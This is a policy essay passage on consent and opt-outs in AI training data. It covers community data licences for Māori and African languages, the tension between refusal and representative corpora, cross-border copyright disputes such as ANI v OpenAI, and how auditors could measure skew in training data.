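Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues at Sony AI (2026) argue in *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* that consent to training is all or nothing, because an owner who agrees has little control over how people later use the model. They propose adding a second check each time a user makes a request. Owners would be opted out by default but could set conditions for particular uses, and an AI agent would compare the request with those conditions. The paper's case study is music, a business in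 which Sony has a large stake.

The idea suits requests that name someone. If a user asks for a song in a particular singer's style, the system can check that singer's conditions. It is much harder to apply to opinions, because an answer about immigration may draw on millions of authors whom neither the user nor the developer can identify. It could still help some groups, such as a religious community that might let a model explain its teachings but not write sermons in the name of its clergy. However, people who never answered a request for permission would be absent, including most people who write informally online.

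### Libraries as suppliers of training text

A government or university can also build its own corpus. Authors Alliance and Northeastern University's library have been planning the Public Interest Corpus, which would turn the collections of libraries and similar institutions into high-quality training data. Smaller developers and researchers could then train on books without having to buy and scan millions of them, which is what Anthropic did.

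A public body can also choose text because it fills a gap, even if no company would pay for it. In principle, it could add local newspapers, transcripts of oral history interviews and radio programmes in dialect, with the speakers' permission. Research on low-resource languages suggests that modest collections of this kind can help considerably. But libraries mostly hold published work. Unless the public body also collects everyday language, its corpus will have the same shortage of informal writing as the free corpora researchers have already built.

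### Communities that prefer to keep control

Some communities don't want to fill these gaps on a developer's terms. In 2018 Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, asked people to record themselves reading Māori phrases. It collected about 300 hours of speech in ten days and used it to build its own speech recognition software. It turned down outside companies that wanted the recordings.

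Te Hiku Media shares data under a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori principle of guardianship. It sees itself as looking after the recordings for the people who made them, and it decides whether a proposed use would benefit Māori. An ordinary open licence would let anyone use the recordings for any purpose, including selling Māori-language services back to Māori people.

The Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence (NOODL), developed for African languages by a team led from the University of Pretoria, has two tiers. People and organisations in Africa and other developing countries can use the data freely, while those in richer countries must agree to give something back, such as money or other support. A start-up in Lagos could therefore train on a collection of Igbo text without the negotiations a Californian company would face. But the tiers depend on where users are, so a community that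 objects to a government or company in its own country may need a different licence.

Communities have several reasons to want control over how AI models represent them, or even to be left out, rather than leave it to outsiders. For generations, schools in New Zealand punished children for speaking Māori, and some families now object to foreign companies profiting from the language. A model's confident mistakes can also mislead learners, and in a language with few speakers, those mistakes may soon outnumber native speakers' sentences online. Some stories and songs are not meant for everyone, and Hutiri and colleagues note that communities may not regard them as any individual's property, which makes it unclear who could consent under copyright law. A minority under surveillance may also be safer if software processes its language poorly.

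Withholding data has limits, though. OpenAI listed more than a thousand hours of Māori audio in the training data for Whisper, its 2022 speech recognition model, despite Te Hiku Media's policy. If a community withholds its own text, a developer can still use outsiders' descriptions of the community, old missionary translations, or text another model made up. The model would then represent the community in other people's words.

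### Consent and representation

These cases show a real conflict. The more people can refuse, the less control anyone has over how representative the remaining text is.

The case for consent is that a company should not impose representation on people, even as a benefit to them. A woman who described her miscarriage to a support group wrote for the other members. It would be odd to tell her that she must let a company use her words because women like her would otherwise be missing from its product. The company earns money from the model, and others can use it to imitate her community or find out how to persuade its members. If her contribution is valuable, the company can ask for it and pay her. Forcing people to contribute may also lead them to stop writing in public, which would leave less text for everyone.

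One argument for permitting more text is that opt-outs can harm people who had no say in them. Suppose 2,000 people write almost everything online in a dialect that a million people speak. If the owner of the writers' main forum opts out of AI training, the other 998,000 speakers may get worse medical advice from models they use every day. Many countries require people to answer a census for a similar reason, since the results affect how governments treat everyone. Individual refusals can each be reasonable and still leave out a whole group. They also give more influence to those who want models to copy them, such as campaigners and state media.

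The census comparison works only up to a point, because a census is limited to certain questions, the law protects the answers, and the results serve a public purpose. None of this is automatically true of a company's corpus. The argument for overriding refusals is also weaker if a developer can repair the harm they cause with text from people who choose to contribute. Text from a few thousand paid contributors might teach a model a dialect's vocabulary and common medical terms, and the contributors would know what they had agreed to. But it would be a poorer substitute for a century of newspapers or the range of views on a busy forum.

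A law could impose a compulsory licence on large publishers but let small communities refuse to license their text. Licence fees can replace the income that a publisher's refusal mostly protects, but not the privacy, sacred knowledge or physical safety that a community's refusal may protect. It would be hard to decide who speaks for a community, because its official leaders might refuse on behalf of younger, poorer or dissenting members who would rather have a model that represents them well.

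### Why one country's rules may not settle the matter

Even if a country balances its own rules carefully, its residents may use models trained under other rules. In the ANI case, the Delhi judge held that Indian copyright law applied because OpenAI had accessed the articles from India. OpenAI asked the court on 21 November 2026 to reverse that finding. It argues that accessing articles alone does not infringe copyright and that the training took place entirely outside India, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI challenges Indian copyright law's reach over AI training done abroad* (2026). ANI replies that the training begins with taking text from its Indian website. The court was due to hear the appeal on 5 December. If OpenAI wins, Indian publishers may be unable to challenge foreign training in Indian courts.

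India's proposed levy would partly address training done abroad by charging a share of revenue rather than charging for copying. A government can more easily tax a company that sells subscriptions in its country than prove what the company copied on a foreign server. The EU's AI Act similarly applies to companies that offer models in the EU. Neither approach works as well for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without paying the developer.

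Many businesses choose Chinese models because they are cheap and good enough. In October 2025 Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said that the American company's customer service assistant relied heavily on Qwen, a family of models from China's Alibaba. A US court ruling about novels or newspapers has no direct effect on what Alibaba trains on. Since 2023 China has required generative AI services for its public to uphold "core socialist values". A company may be more likely to notice the influence of those values if it uses a Chinese model to summarise political news than if it uses one to answer questions about refunds.

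Licensing costs could push more companies toward foreign models. If a strict rule made an American model $1 more expensive per thousand customer conversations, a business with 100 million conversations a year would save $100,000 by switching to an otherwise equivalent foreign model. If enough businesses switched, the rule would give American authors more control over American models but reduce the number of people those models serve. How often this would happen is unknown, since companies also choose models for quality, security and customer support.

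National projects have the same weakness. The Norwegian agreement places no conditions on how a foreign model was trained before the library builds on it. If the library started from such a model, as the researchers did with Mistral 7B in one of their experiments, the resulting model would be trained on both the Norwegian newspapers the library had paid for and a much larger corpus collected under other countries' rules.

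### Whether outsiders could detect a skew

No one can judge these policies without knowing what developers train on. The summaries of training content that the EU requires will help with the largest sources. If a developer scraped 33.6 million domains, the number in Common Crawl's June 2026 crawl, a list of the top 10% would name nearly 3.4 million. Researchers could sort these by language and country and see whether most of a country's leading newspapers were missing.

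But the list would leave out more than 30 million smaller sites, and the European Commission's template doesn't require developers to report how much text came from each site they name. The template covers the types of text and the languages in the corpus, but not the share of each. For licensed text, developers only have to disclose that they have agreements and which media those agreements cover, not who sold the rights. A list of domains also wouldn't show how a developer filtered and reweighted the text afterwards, which can change the mix more than opt-outs do.

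The Parliament's resolution would strengthen disclosure by presuming that a developer infringed copyright unless it met its transparency obligations. That would help a novelist find out whether a company copied her books, but it would not reveal how much of a corpus is in Yoruba, or whether the Yoruba text contains anything besides Bible verses and encyclopedia articles.

A regulator or an independent researcher could answer such questions by auditing the corpus without publishing it. The auditor would draw random documents from the final training mix, sort them by language, region and register, and publish only the totals. Suppose dialect writing makes up 0.1% of the documents. A sample of 100,000 would contain about 100 of them, give or take 10. If half the dialect writing later disappeared, a new sample would contain about 50, and the auditor could be confident that the drop was real.

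Sorting the documents correctly would be harder. If a program mislabeled one in every thousand ordinary documents as dialect, it would add about 100 false cases and double the apparent amount of dialect text. Speakers of the dialect would have to check a sample by hand. Sorting by region is harder still, because a .com address reveals little about where an author lives, and many people write about places they have left.

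Auditors can also test the finished model by asking the same questions in several languages and dialects. This shows whether some users get worse answers, but not why. To find out whether licensing is responsible, they would need counts of the text in the corpus after each stage of preparation: collection, removal for legal reasons, quality filtering and reweighting. The Apertus developers have published some of these counts. The EU's template doesn't require commercial developers to do the same, although those that remove opted-out text already have to identify it.
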